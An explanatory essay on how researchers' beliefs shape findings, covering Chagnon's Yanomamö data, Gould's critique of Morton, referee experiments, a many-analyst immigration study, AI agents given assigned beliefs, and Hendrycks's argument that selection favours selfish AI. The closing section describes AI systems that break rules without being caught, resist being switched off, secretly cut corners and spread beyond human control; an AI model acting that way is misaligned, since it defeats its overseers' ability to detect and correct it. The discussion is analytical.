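The killers were much older. More than half of them were over 41, compared with 19% of the other men, and nearly a third of the other men were under 25, when few Yanomamö men have children. To remove most of this difference, we can work out how many children the other men would have had if as many of them had been in each age group as there were killers:

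(5 × 0.18 + 14 × 0.86 + 43 × 2.02 + 75 × 4.19) / 137 = 3.02

After adjusting for age, killers had about 1.6 times as many children as other men, instead of 3.1 times. The same adjustment gives an average of 1.63 wives for killers and 1.00 for the others. Killers had more wives and more children in every age group, but most of the threefold difference in children came from comparing older men with younger ones.

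Chagnon published all the data needed for this calculation, so it would be unfair to accuse him of hiding the problem. But in his abstract he wrote that killers had more wives and offspring, without mentioning age. The version that later circulated, that killers had over three times as many children as other men *of the same age*, contradicts his table. In the two oldest groups, which contain most of the killers, they had 1.4 and 1.7 times as many.

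### Age, headmen and the dead

Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist who explains Yanomamö warfare by competition for material goods, objected that killers tended to be older and were more likely to be headmen, who usually have more wives. Douglas Fry, who studies peaceful societies, added that the oldest age group spanned more than 30 years, so if the killers in it were older than the other men, they had also had more time to father children. In *The discussion* (Chagnon and Fry, 2011), a record of an online argument from 2008, Fry reported that age alone accounted for 56% of the killers' advantage, and that age and headmanship together could account for all of it on the most generous plausible assumptions.

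Chagnon replied that Fry had assumed an even spread of ages within each group. The Yanomamö do not count their ages in years, so Chagnon had estimated them from people's appearance, and most of his estimates for adults were round numbers such as 30 or 40. His objection to Fry's precise figure is fair, but it also shows how rough the original age groups were. Fry asked for the average age of the killers and of the other men, but Chagnon left the discussion the next day without giving either. Readers can therefore be confident that the advantage was much less than threefold, but cannot tell how far below 1.6 it might be.

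The argument over headmen is harder to settle. Every headman in the study was a killer. Chagnon had repeated his comparison without 13 headmen, and Fry asked why he had not removed 20, the number of headmen given in an earlier paper on much the same population. Chagnon answered that many small lineages have no formal head and that Fry had invented the other seven.

Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* points out that removing headmen from the analysis isn't obviously right. If killing helps a man become headman, and headmen attract more wives, removing them hides part of what he gains by killing. But if men become headmen because they have many relatives, and large families also go on more raids, keeping headmen in wrongly attributes the effect of family size to killing. Chagnon had some evidence against the second possibility. The three largest descent groups contained 49.4% of the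 population and 48.9% of the killers, so killers did not come disproportionately from large families.

Chagnon counted only living men, which would make violence look more rewarding than it was if many men died trying to become killers. He raised this problem himself and responded with data on 15 recent killings. Four of the victims were women and nine were men under 30, and he thought that few if any of the men had killed. But a young man who died on his first raid would not have killed anyone either, so the data do not rule out that men died trying to become killers.

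A rough calculation assumes that every man who never killed lived past 41 and had an average of 4.19 children, while some killers died in their late twenties with an average of 1.57. For the objection to hold, more than half of the killers would have to die young to cancel the advantage of those who survived. That is a large share, even in a population where violence caused about 30% of adult male deaths. The missing dead probably made the advantage look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

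Even if killers did have a reproductive advantage, that would not show that killing caused it. Chagnon suggested that some men were more ambitious, hard-working and willing to take risks for their relatives, which made them both more likely to kill and more attractive as husbands. The result also doesn't hold for every violent society. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* used the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors from a people who may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. The more aggressive warriors had fewer surviving descendants or other signs of reproductive success than the milder ones. Because the study compared warriors with each other rather than killers with other men, it doesn't contradict Chagnon's figures, but it does count against treating them as a general rule about human evolution.

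Chagnon suspected that politics motivated much of the criticism, and he wrote that opponents rejected his data without examining it. That may have been true of some, but Fry based his argument on Chagnon's own table.

An earlier dispute had gone better because the opponents first discussed how to test it. Marvin Harris, Ferguson's teacher, believed that the Yanomamö fought over scarce animal protein. In 1975 Chagnon met Harris and asked what data would help decide the question. By Chagnon's account, Harris promised to eat his hat if the Yanomamö got the protein equivalent of one Big Mac a day. Chagnon's team measured their diet and found they ate well over that amount. This was good evidence against a protein shortage, but it did not prove Chagnon's view that wars usually began over women.

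### *Darkness in El Dorado*

In 2000 the journalist Patrick Tierney published *Darkness in El Dorado*, which accused scientists and journalists, chiefly Chagnon, of devastating the Yanomamö. The gravest charge was that Chagnon and the geneticist James Neel had caused or worsened a deadly measles epidemic in 1968 by using a dangerous vaccine. That November, as Skeptic recounts, a panel of experts attacked the book in front of about a thousand people at the annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association. None of the researchers on the programme specialised in the Yanomamö. According to Science (2001), the association's representatives said the field was too bitterly divided for them to find a neutral expert.

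The association nevertheless held an inquiry. Its report, which the board accepted in 2002, rejected the charge about the epidemic but criticised Chagnon's conduct and his portrayal of the Yanomamö. In 2005 members voted 846 to 338 to withdraw the board's acceptance of the report, after critics argued that the association had judged a colleague without fair procedures.

An accusation of causing deaths deserves an investigation, and much of this one concerned ethical questions that birth data could not settle. But the association endorsed findings about a member before it had a procedure that both his friends and his enemies could trust. It then had to withdraw its endorsement, so each side could go on believing what it had before. The affair also did not help answer whether killers had more children.

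### Gould's charge against Morton

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who died in 1851, collected about a thousand human skulls and measured their internal volume. He thought human races had separate origins, and he wrote about many non-Europeans with contempt. For his first major book, in 1839, he measured the skulls by filling them with seed. Repeated measurements varied too much, so he switched to lead shot and published new figures in the 1840s.

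Gould calculated that switching from seed to shot raised the average for African skulls by 5.4 cubic inches but the average for Caucasian skulls by only 1.8. Seed can be packed tightly or loosely, while shot packs more consistently, so Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously underfilled African skulls when he used seed. He imagined Morton shaking seed into a small Caucasian skull and pushing it down with his thumb. Gould published the argument in *Science* in 1978 and repeated it in his book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981).

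This was a clever way to look for bias. It compared a method that the measurer's expectations could influence with one that they couldn't, so any difference between the results should reflect those expectations. But the comparison works only if both methods were used on the same skulls. Morton had published individual seed measurements only for Native American skulls, so Gould had to guess which African and Caucasian skulls Morton had measured in 1839.

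### Whether the measurements were accurate

Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of Morton's skulls, nearly half of those for which he had published a capacity, and judged that he had mismeasured only seven. His three largest overestimates were of two skulls he classed as "Negro" and one from a Seminole, the opposite of what racial bias would predict. The four underestimates were all of Native American skulls, which fits Gould's suspicion better, but Lewis and colleagues found that this pattern could easily have arisen by chance.

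Lewis and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the claim that Morton's bias affected his measurements. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, pointed out that they had checked the wrong measurements: those made with shot, which Gould had always accepted as accurate, rather than those made with seed, which he had challenged. Accurate measurements with shot are about equally likely whether or not Morton had misused the seed, so the new measurements are almost no evidence for or against Gould's main argument. The journal invited Lewis and colleagues to respond, but they declined and referred readers to their original paper.

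That paper did discuss the seed. Some Native American skulls had gained as much as 12 cubic inches when Morton switched to shot, while others had lost as much as 10, and Lewis and colleagues thought such scattered errors made bias unlikely. But random errors mostly cancel out in an average, which weakens their argument. With this much scatter, an average over 18 skulls would typically be wrong by only about 0.7 cubic inches, so random error alone could hardly explain a gap of 3.6 between African and Caucasian skulls.

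Better evidence came from Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, found handwritten measurements of at least 51 skulls in it, and showed that they were almost certainly some of the missing seed measurements. For example, they included two skulls that Morton had borrowed around 1839 and never added to his collection. For 42 of the skulls, Mitchell could compare seed and shot directly:

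| Group, in Morton's classification | Average increase by Gould's estimate (cubic inches) | Average increase for the same skulls | Skulls compared, out of the 1839 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5 of 29 |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 | 111 of 147 |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 | 22 of 52 |

The African skulls now show a smaller increase than the Caucasian ones, the reverse of Gould's result. Mitchell found no significant difference between the three groups. Five African skulls is a very small sample, and Mitchell acknowledged that Gould could still be right if someone finds the other measurements. But Gould's estimate now gives little reason to think he was right.

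Mitchell thought Gould had probably been misled because some of the skulls were borrowed. Gould had compared the seed average for 29 African skulls with the shot average for the 18 that Gould believed Morton had kept. If the 11 borrowed skulls were smaller, leaving them out would have raised the average even if Morton had measured every skull perfectly. But to explain the whole discrepancy, they would need to have been about nine cubic inches smaller on average, more than a tenth of a typical skull's capacity. That is a large difference, though possible in such a small and haphazard collection, and Gould may also have been wrong about which skulls Morton kept.

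### Whether the averages were sound

Gould also accused Morton of calculating averages in a way that made Native American skulls look small. Morton had averaged all the skulls together, which gives more weight to peoples with more skulls in the collection. Gould preferred to average each people's skulls separately and then average the results. For example, if a collection contains 30 skulls averaging 76 cubic inches from one people and 10 averaging 88 from another, Morton's method gives 79 cubic inches and Gould's gives 82.

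The choice of method hardly mattered in Morton's 1839 data. Lewis and colleagues got 80.2 cubic inches by Morton's method and 79.9 by the one Gould preferred. Gould had reported 83.8 because he left out peoples with fewer than four skulls, as well as six small skulls that his own rule should have included. For Morton's later figures, Gould raised the Native American average from 79 to 86, partly by counting only skulls that Morton had also measured with seed, a restriction he did not apply to the other groups. Without it, his average would have been about 83. He also gave the Caucasian average as 85 when it should have been 87.

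Gould's mistakes reduced the differences between the groups, which was the result he favoured. He had inferred Morton's bias partly from the direction of Morton's mistakes, and by the same reasoning Gould looks at least as biased. Lewis and colleagues made this accusation, although Weisberg and Paul thought it undeserved. Gould was also wrong to say that Morton had never reported separate averages for Native American peoples. Morton had done so at least 12 times in the book that Gould cited, and had remarked that the Iroquois average was close to the Caucasian one. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* later questioned Gould's treatment of an early American army intelligence test in the book where he criticised Morton.

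Even so, Morton's averages are not meaningful. The philosophers Jonathan Kaplan and Massimo Pigliucci and the biologist Joshua Banta argued in *Gould on Morton, Redux* (2015) that Gould was right to reject Morton's analysis but wrong to think he could replace it with a better one. Morton had taken whatever skulls people sent or lent him, and many of his groups were not biological populations. If a collector receives more women's skulls from one place than from another, the averages will differ even if the two peoples have the same skull sizes. No method of averaging can make such a collection representative of a continent.

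### Whether the interpretation was biased

Morton could have measured every skull correctly and still drawn a biased conclusion. Mitchell tested this by comparing him with Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist who opposed slavery. In 1836 Tiedemann published the capacities of 248 skulls, which he had measured by filling them with millet seed. Caucasian skulls held the most on average and African skulls the least, as in Morton's book three years later, but Tiedemann never calculated those averages. He saw that the ranges overlapped widely and concluded that anatomy gave no reason to place Africans below Europeans in intellect or morals.

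Morton reported averages and paid little attention to the ranges. In Tiedemann's data, the African and Caucasian averages differed by about 2.4 ounces of seed, while the largest African skull held 29 ounces more than the smallest. The averages show that the groups differ, but the ranges show that a skull's size is a poor guide to which group it came from. According to Mitchell, neither Morton nor Tiedemann explained why he chose one statistic over the other, and each man's choice suited his beliefs about race and slavery.

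Lewis and colleagues doubted that Morton equated skull size with intelligence, but Mitchell found that Morton's opinions of the races' mental abilities closely followed the order of his averages. Neither Morton nor Tiedemann had measured intelligence, so neither Morton's averages nor Tiedemann's ranges could have justified a conclusion about it. Lewis and colleagues attribute most of the variation in skull capacity between human populations to climate.

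Tiedemann was right to reject the ranking, but his method had a weakness too. A range depends only on the largest and smallest skulls, and it tends to widen as a collection grows. With enough skulls, the ranges of two groups would overlap even if their averages were far apart.

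## Controlled tests: the same evidence given to researchers with opposed views

Nobody can find out whether Morton would have reported ranges instead of averages if he had shared Tiedemann's beliefs. But experimenters can test how living researchers' beliefs affect their judgment by changing only a study's conclusion, or by giving the same data to people who disagree.

### Referees and unwelcome results

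Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975), in *Publish or Politic*, sent psychologists acting as referees a short report that compared the well-being of student political activists with that of other students. Its two versions were identical except that the results and discussion swapped the two groups. The referees, some more liberal than others, thought they were helping to test a new evaluation form.

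Liberal referees sometimes favoured publication more when the activists came out well. If politics had no influence, the swap should have affected liberal and less liberal referees equally. The swap made little difference to referees' answers about specific points of scientific quality. Together, these results suggest that politics had more influence on the overall verdict, perhaps because judging whether a paper is worth publishing leaves more to taste than judging one part of its method. Borjas and Breznau, who cite the experiment in their 2026 paper on immigration research, mention only that liberal referees preferred the version that favoured the activists.

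In *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?*, Finseraas summarises a similar experiment run with Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud in 2022. They asked Norwegian social scientists to judge an invented trial of dialogue meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Some read that the meetings had made people's attitudes more liberal, and others read that the meetings had made them less liberal. The design was the same, but those who read the less liberal result rated the study lower in quality and importance. The social scientists also judged an invented study of robots in elderly care, and changing its conclusion did not affect their ratings.

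Finseraas reports that 82% of Norwegian social scientists support one of four left-leaning parties, compared with 44% of voters. The experiment therefore measured how a mostly left-wing profession treats an unwelcome result. A mostly conservative profession might treat results it dislikes the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

Reviewers can also resist a result for reasons unrelated to politics. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective. They also agreed poorly with each other, so an author cannot infer much from one hostile report.

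An honest referee can sometimes have good reason to think less of a study because of its conclusion. Suppose a referee is 90% sure that dialogue meetings make people more tolerant. Suppose also that one study in five has a hidden flaw that makes its result no better than a coin toss, and that each of the others has a 90% chance of being right. The probability of a hidden flaw is then 41% for a study that finds the meetings made people less tolerant, and 13% for one that finds what the referee expected.

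But the referee must not use those doubts to reduce the study's weight as evidence. Before anyone knows the result, such a study has an 82% chance of being right, so its likelihood ratio is 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6, whatever the result. This should lower the referee's confidence from 90% to 66%. A referee who first raises the chance of a flaw to 41%, and then discounts the study accordingly, ends at 76%. That referee has counted the original opinion twice, which distorts the conclusion even if politics played no part.

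Abramowitz and colleagues, like the Norwegian team, measured referees' ratings but not how far the referees changed their minds, so their experiments cannot distinguish honest doubt from double counting. The Norwegian ratings of importance are harder to justify, because a sound study that overturns a common belief is usually more important than one that confirms it.

### Seventy-one teams and one question

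Politics may have more influence when researchers choose how to analyse their data than when referees review the paper. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) predicted economists' politics from their writing and compared it with their published estimates on topics such as the minimum wage. Predicted liberals tended to report estimates that support government intervention, while predicted conservatives tended to report estimates that support leaving markets alone. But economists choose their own questions and data, and these choices may explain some of the pattern.

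A many-analyst study removes that difficulty. In 2018 Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke recruited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. 158 people in 71 teams submitted results. Every team received the same international survey data and began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect. The teams then extended that study however they thought best.

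The teams submitted 1,253 models, each estimating how much public support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Even without the highest and lowest tenths, the estimates ranged from a fall of 7.1 points to a rise of 5.2.

Before seeing the data, the researchers said on a seven-point scale whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Nearly half chose one of the two most relaxed answers, and nobody chose the toughest. Borjas and Breznau later used these replies to classify a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen one of the two most relaxed answers. They normally classified a team as anti-immigration if at least one member wanted much tougher laws.

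| Teams | Number of teams | Estimates | Average estimate | Large, significant negative estimates | Large, significant positive estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 575 | 0.014 | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Moderate | 31 | 544 | −0.008 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | 134 | −0.019 | 11.9% | 3.7% |

The averages differ in the direction one would expect if politics mattered, but the gap of 0.033 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is small compared with the spread of the estimates. The percentages of large negative estimates look more striking, but one or two teams could have produced all of those on the anti-immigration side, since 11.9% of 134 is only 16 estimates and the typical team submitted 12. The pro-immigration teams also produced 16 large negative estimates.

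Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for the teams' size, academic disciplines, statistical skill and experience of the topic. The gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031), which would be very unlikely to arise by chance if politics made no difference.

They attributed about two-thirds of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey's questions about different programmes into one score
- whether to count the immigrants already in a country or the net number arriving
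- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble each other
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single choice explained much. For example, 24% of the anti-immigration teams' models and 25% of the pro-immigration teams' models included every country. But the teams used 58 combinations of the five choices, and only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average results. Borjas and Breznau assigned each model the average estimate for its combination. On this measure, the two camps differed by 0.058, which is 68% of 0.085.

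This calculation exaggerates how much the five choices explain. If only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is that team's own result. The five choices then seem to explain the result completely, even if something else about the analysis produced it. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, many combinations were probably used by only one team.

Four or five other participants had also graded each design without seeing its results. The moderate teams' designs scored highest, and the pro-immigration teams' lowest. This could mean strong views lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that graders may have preferred conventional designs, and an unusual design is sometimes better.

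### Why the disciplines matter

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. Much of their argument concerns the adjustment for disciplines. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) report that with no adjustment and each team counted equally, the gap between the camps was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adjusting only for disciplines doubled the gap to 0.10.

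An adjustment can legitimately reveal a hidden gap. Suppose that within every discipline, pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.04 higher than anti-immigration teams. Suppose also that sociologists, because of their training, report estimates 0.06 lower than economists with the same politics. If eight in ten pro-immigration teams are sociologists and eight in ten anti-immigration teams are economists, the two effects almost cancel out, leaving an overall gap of only 0.004. Comparing teams within each discipline shows the 0.04 gap.

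Statisticians call this suppression. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes a paper in which Auspurg and Brüderl warned that suppression is rare and often indicates a badly specified model unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau did give a reason to adjust, since disciplines teach different methods and may also attract or produce different politics. But they did not explain why these differences would hide a political gap rather than create a false one.

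The adjustment also removed some teams from the comparison. Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into detailed categories by their members' disciplines. The model estimates the effect of politics by comparing teams within a category, so a team alone in its category cannot affect the estimate. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that these estimates contradicted the supposed link with ideology. When they changed the categories so that the four teams counted, the link was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from an earlier paper Breznau had co-written on the same data.

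They tried 84 models and could not distinguish the effect of ideology from zero in 81 of them. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models of their own and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a looser standard of significance. Neither count comes from a random sample of reasonable models, because each pair of authors chose what to vary. If hundreds of models share a questionable choice, their results cannot show whether that choice was sound. The reason the two pairs disagree is therefore much more informative than the number of models on each side.

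In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. They may be right that it was not an error, because a team that is alone in its category always drops out of this kind of comparison. But the result still depends on the exclusion, even if the exclusion was deliberate or normal.

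In a June 2026 version of the reply, they added that Auspurg and Brüderl had checked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, which they said suggested bias. Auspurg and Brüderl might be biased, or they might have picked studies that already looked doubtful. Neither possibility affects whether four teams dropped out, which anyone can check using the public data and code.

There is also some doubt about which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A reader commenting on the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state. The researchers' attitudes to immigration had almost no correlation (−0.08) with whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes, which supports this doubt. Their expectations also had no significant effect on their estimates.

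These criticisms do not undermine the finding that results varied widely between teams, and neither side disputes it. Competent people with the same data and the same question reached opposite answers. The link between their answers and their politics is much less certain. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 is compatible with anything from no effect to one larger than Borjas and Breznau reported, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether politics influenced the analyses.

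The 2022 conclusion by Breznau and his colleagues that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results was not good evidence against political influence either, because their model included the design choices along with the researchers' attitudes. If politics affects results through the design, adjusting for the design hides that effect. Removing headmen from Chagnon's comparison carries the same risk.

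### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Even a well-established link between teams' politics and their results would not have proved that politics caused the results, because nobody can assign people their politics at random. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) instead assigned beliefs to AI agents in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. The agents were programs, built on a language model, that could write and run their own statistical code.

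The agents worked on four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two short descriptions of scientists with opposing beliefs. They ran 20 agents with each description, which made 160 analyses. The experiment went as follows:

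1. Each agent received its description, the data and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously.
2. It designed and ran ten statistical models, then reviewed the results and ran ten more, until it had completed ten rounds.
3. It chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.
4. A different AI model read a summary of that analysis and decided whether it contained a serious error of method.

The reviewing model passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. In these analyses, agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap in the estimated effect was 0.020. The gap persisted when Miao and colleagues used a different AI model and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

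The best evidence comes from a test in which Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 on average. Since there was no effect to find, the gap must have come from how the agents analysed the data.

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap developed. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. Over the next nine, they explored increasingly different models and the gap widened. It widened again when agents chose a main finding that fitted their assigned belief better than the average model in their last round. Bias therefore affected both which models the agents explored and which finding they chose. Readers of a study by human researchers usually see only the chosen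 finding.

In one example, two agents found similar small negative effects of immigration in simple models. The agent with the anti-immigration description accepted them as evidence. The agent with the pro-immigration description objected that differences between countries could explain the effects, and decided to adjust for those differences. The objection was sound, and the other agent should have considered it too.

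That single example may be misleading, because across all the models that adjustment made negative results slightly more likely, so it was a poor way to reach a pro-immigration conclusion. The choice of immigration measure is better evidence of bias. Models that counted immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, while models that counted net arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents counted net arrivals more often than the anti-immigration agents did, and counted immigrants already in a country less often.

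The AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses, but that doesn't mean 86% were sound. Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. A majority passed 31 of the 40, though the reviewers often disagreed. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 (70%), but two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The reviews show that a typical reader who saw only a summary would have accepted most of these analyses, whichever side the analyses favoured.

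### What the agents can tell us about people

Miao and colleagues report that the agents reproduced 72% of the "human ideological gap" on immigration. This figure deserves very little weight. They took the human results from Borjas and Breznau's study, where the existence of a political gap is in dispute. They also labelled a team anti-immigration if its members expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, and pro-immigration if they did not, instead of using the members' views on immigration policy. Anti-immigration teams produced 516 estimates under this method, compared with 134 under Borjas and Breznau's. Since the researchers' expectations were almost unrelated to their attitudes, the two studies compared different groups.

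An assigned persona also differs from a conviction. The descriptions given to the agents went beyond politics. The pro-immigration one, for instance, said that immigration does not undermine support for social programmes and may increase it. Before every round, the agents received an instruction to recall their perspective. Although nobody asked them for a particular answer, a program trained to follow instructions may have treated the description as a request for one. Miao and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which merely framing the task in a particular direction changed AI analysts' results only modestly.

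People with strong political beliefs may also care about being right, or fear embarrassment if a colleague finds a mistake. But their desire for a particular conclusion may be far stronger than anything comparable in a program. The experiment shows that opposed beliefs can lead to opposite conclusions through a series of individually defensible choices, but not how often this happens to human researchers.

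With the agents, each set of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone who wants a particular answer can now search quickly and cheaply for a respectable way to reach it.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues proposed a remedy that relies on the same low cost. Agents with opposing beliefs, and others with no assigned belief, can run a range of plausible analyses, and readers can then see where a published result falls among the results. The m-value measures this as the probability that an analysis drawn from the plausible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported.

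The m-value is double the smaller of two shares: the share of analyses that give a result at least as high as the reported one, and the share that give a result at least as low. Suppose agents analyse field records of a bird in 200 plausible ways to find out how many extra chicks survive when an unrelated neighbour helps to feed them. A biologist has reported 0.8 extra chicks per nest, but only four of the 200 analyses give 0.8 or more. That is 2%, so the m-value is 0.04. If the biologist had reported 0.3 extra chicks, and 70 analyses gave that many or more, the m-value would be 0.70.

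The more familiar p-value measures how often chance alone would produce such a strong result if the same analysis were run on new data. The m-value instead varies the analysis and keeps the data fixed. One human analysis in the immigration study found a negative effect so strong that its p-value was practically zero, but its m-value was 0.03. Chance in the survey could hardly explain the result, but few other ways of analysing the survey would have produced it.

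Miao and colleagues built their range from 4,392 models that had passed review. The central 95% of that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of uncertainty reported for a single analysis, so on this question the choice of method mattered more than chance variation in who answered the survey.

Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of the human analyses they examined had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had picked their methods at random from the same range as the agents. They attribute the excess largely to selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents had never tried, and these could give extreme results even if nobody chose them for that reason.

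A low m-value also shows only that a result is unusual, not why it is unusual or whether it is wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 analysts compared Yanomamö killers with other men without adjusting for age, and two adjusted for it. Those two would report a much smaller advantage for killers than the other 98 would, and their m-value would be only 0.04, even though their analysis was better.

### How far this applies to evolution

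None of these experiments was about cooperation or competition among animals. They apply best to disputes over claims that rest on many observations and many choices of method, such as Chagnon's comparison of killers with other men. Biologists also make such choices, and Miao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elliot Gould and colleagues in which different analysts of the same data in ecology and evolutionary biology reached different estimates. Such variation means that politics could influence a result, but does not show that it did.

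The experiments apply much less to the algebra of group selection, which leaves little room for judgement. They apply only loosely to Kropotkin, who collected cases instead of analysing a fixed set of data. Still, his request to Nettlau for examples of workers supporting strikers resembles the agents' exploration, because in both cases a belief about the answer affected the search before there was any final result to select.

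The coffee results suggest caution in blaming politics. Few people have political convictions about coffee, but agents with opposing beliefs about it reached different conclusions. Mahoney's reviewers resisted results that contradicted their theories. A biologist who unfairly rejects a paper on group selection may likewise be defending a theory learned from a mentor.

Critics have linked group selection to both progressive and conservative values, so an experimenter could not assume which result a left-wing biologist would prefer. Well before sending the manuscript, the experimenter would have to ask each referee which result they preferred.

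Such an experiment could test David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson's complaint that reviewers reject papers for using the term "group selection". An editor could send half the referees a manuscript that uses the term and the other half the same manuscript with the same mathematics described as kin selection. Lower marks for the first version would be evidence of prejudice against the label, independent of the Wilsons' account. To find out whether politics contributed to the prejudice, the editor would also need to compare the marks with what the referees had said beforehand about their politics and preferred theory.

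## Arguments and declared interests in disputes over AI risk and cooperation

Kin selection and group selection have reappeared in a dispute about AI. Some researchers think that competition will favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they have anything like a motive. A separate dispute is about whether companies and governments can cooperate to slow AI development. The answer to one does not settle the other. For example, someone who expects AI systems to stay docile might still want a slowdown because criminals could misuse them.

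### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued in these steps:

1. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which Richard Lewontin, the critic of sociobiology, had set out. Individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.
2. AI systems meet all three. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.
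3. Competition pushes companies to hand over more decisions, because a company that checks everything falls behind one that doesn't.
4. Some harmful traits help a system spread. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. A system that is awkward to switch off is more likely to stay in use.
5. The processes that produce cooperation among animals will not protect people.
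6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks defended the fifth step by examining theories of altruism one at a time. He argued that kin selection would not make AI systems altruistic toward people, because the two share no inherited information. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, but his conclusion holds because the rule's condition for altruism, *rb* > *c*, cannot be met when relatedness (*r*) is zero. He argued that group selection would not work either, because a group made up only of AI systems would eventually outperform a mixed one, and competition between groups tends to make them hostile to outsiders.

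Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, lasts only while people have something to offer. In the simplest model, helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is greater than what the helper gives up divided by what it gets in return. If an AI system gives up 1 unit to help and people return 5, any chance above 20% is enough. If people can return only 0.9, helping is not worthwhile even when another meeting is certain.

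The first two steps are sound but establish little, because Lewontin's conditions also hold for harmless things. Hendrycks applied them to web browsers, car designs and musical genres. He answered that AI systems differ because they can act for themselves, so his argument depends mostly on the fourth step. His animal examples for that step include lions that kill cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. These examples show that selection can produce selfishness but not how often it does, and Kropotkin's pelicans have the same limitation as evidence for cooperation.

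Hendrycks also used "selfish" very broadly. He counted an AI system as selfish if it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, even if it has no information about human beings. Selfish AI is almost certain under that definition, but most of it would be no more dangerous than earlier machines that replaced workers, such as the power loom.

### Whether people breed AI systems or let them run wild

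In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Engineers foresee some effects of their changes, make large leaps and borrow ideas from rival companies. AI development therefore resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves, and breeders can select for docility. They agreed with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems were to "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

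Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argued that people who seem to be in control usually choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection. This part of the disagreement is mostly about words, but the factual question is whether people notice harmful traits often enough to remove them.

Suppose that AI systems which secretly cut corners get more done, so companies make 5% more copies of them than of other systems in each round. If companies also catch and withdraw a share *d* of these systems each round, the corner-cutters spread only when 1.05 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 1, or when *d* is below about 4.8%. If companies catch 1% each round, corner-cutters rise from 10% of all systems to 90% in about 113 rounds. If companies catch 10%, the corner-cutters' share falls. The outcome depends on the size of the advantage and the rate of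 detection, and we can't learn either by calling the process natural or artificial.

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the argument in *Evolvable AI*. Szathmáry had earlier written a book on evolution with John Maynard Smith, whose haystack model had helped to discredit group selection. The three scientists distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control, and warned that AI was moving towards the second kind. Farmers select cattle for milk, which does not make the animals harder to control, but companies select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. Anyone can also download open-weight models for free, then copy and alter them.

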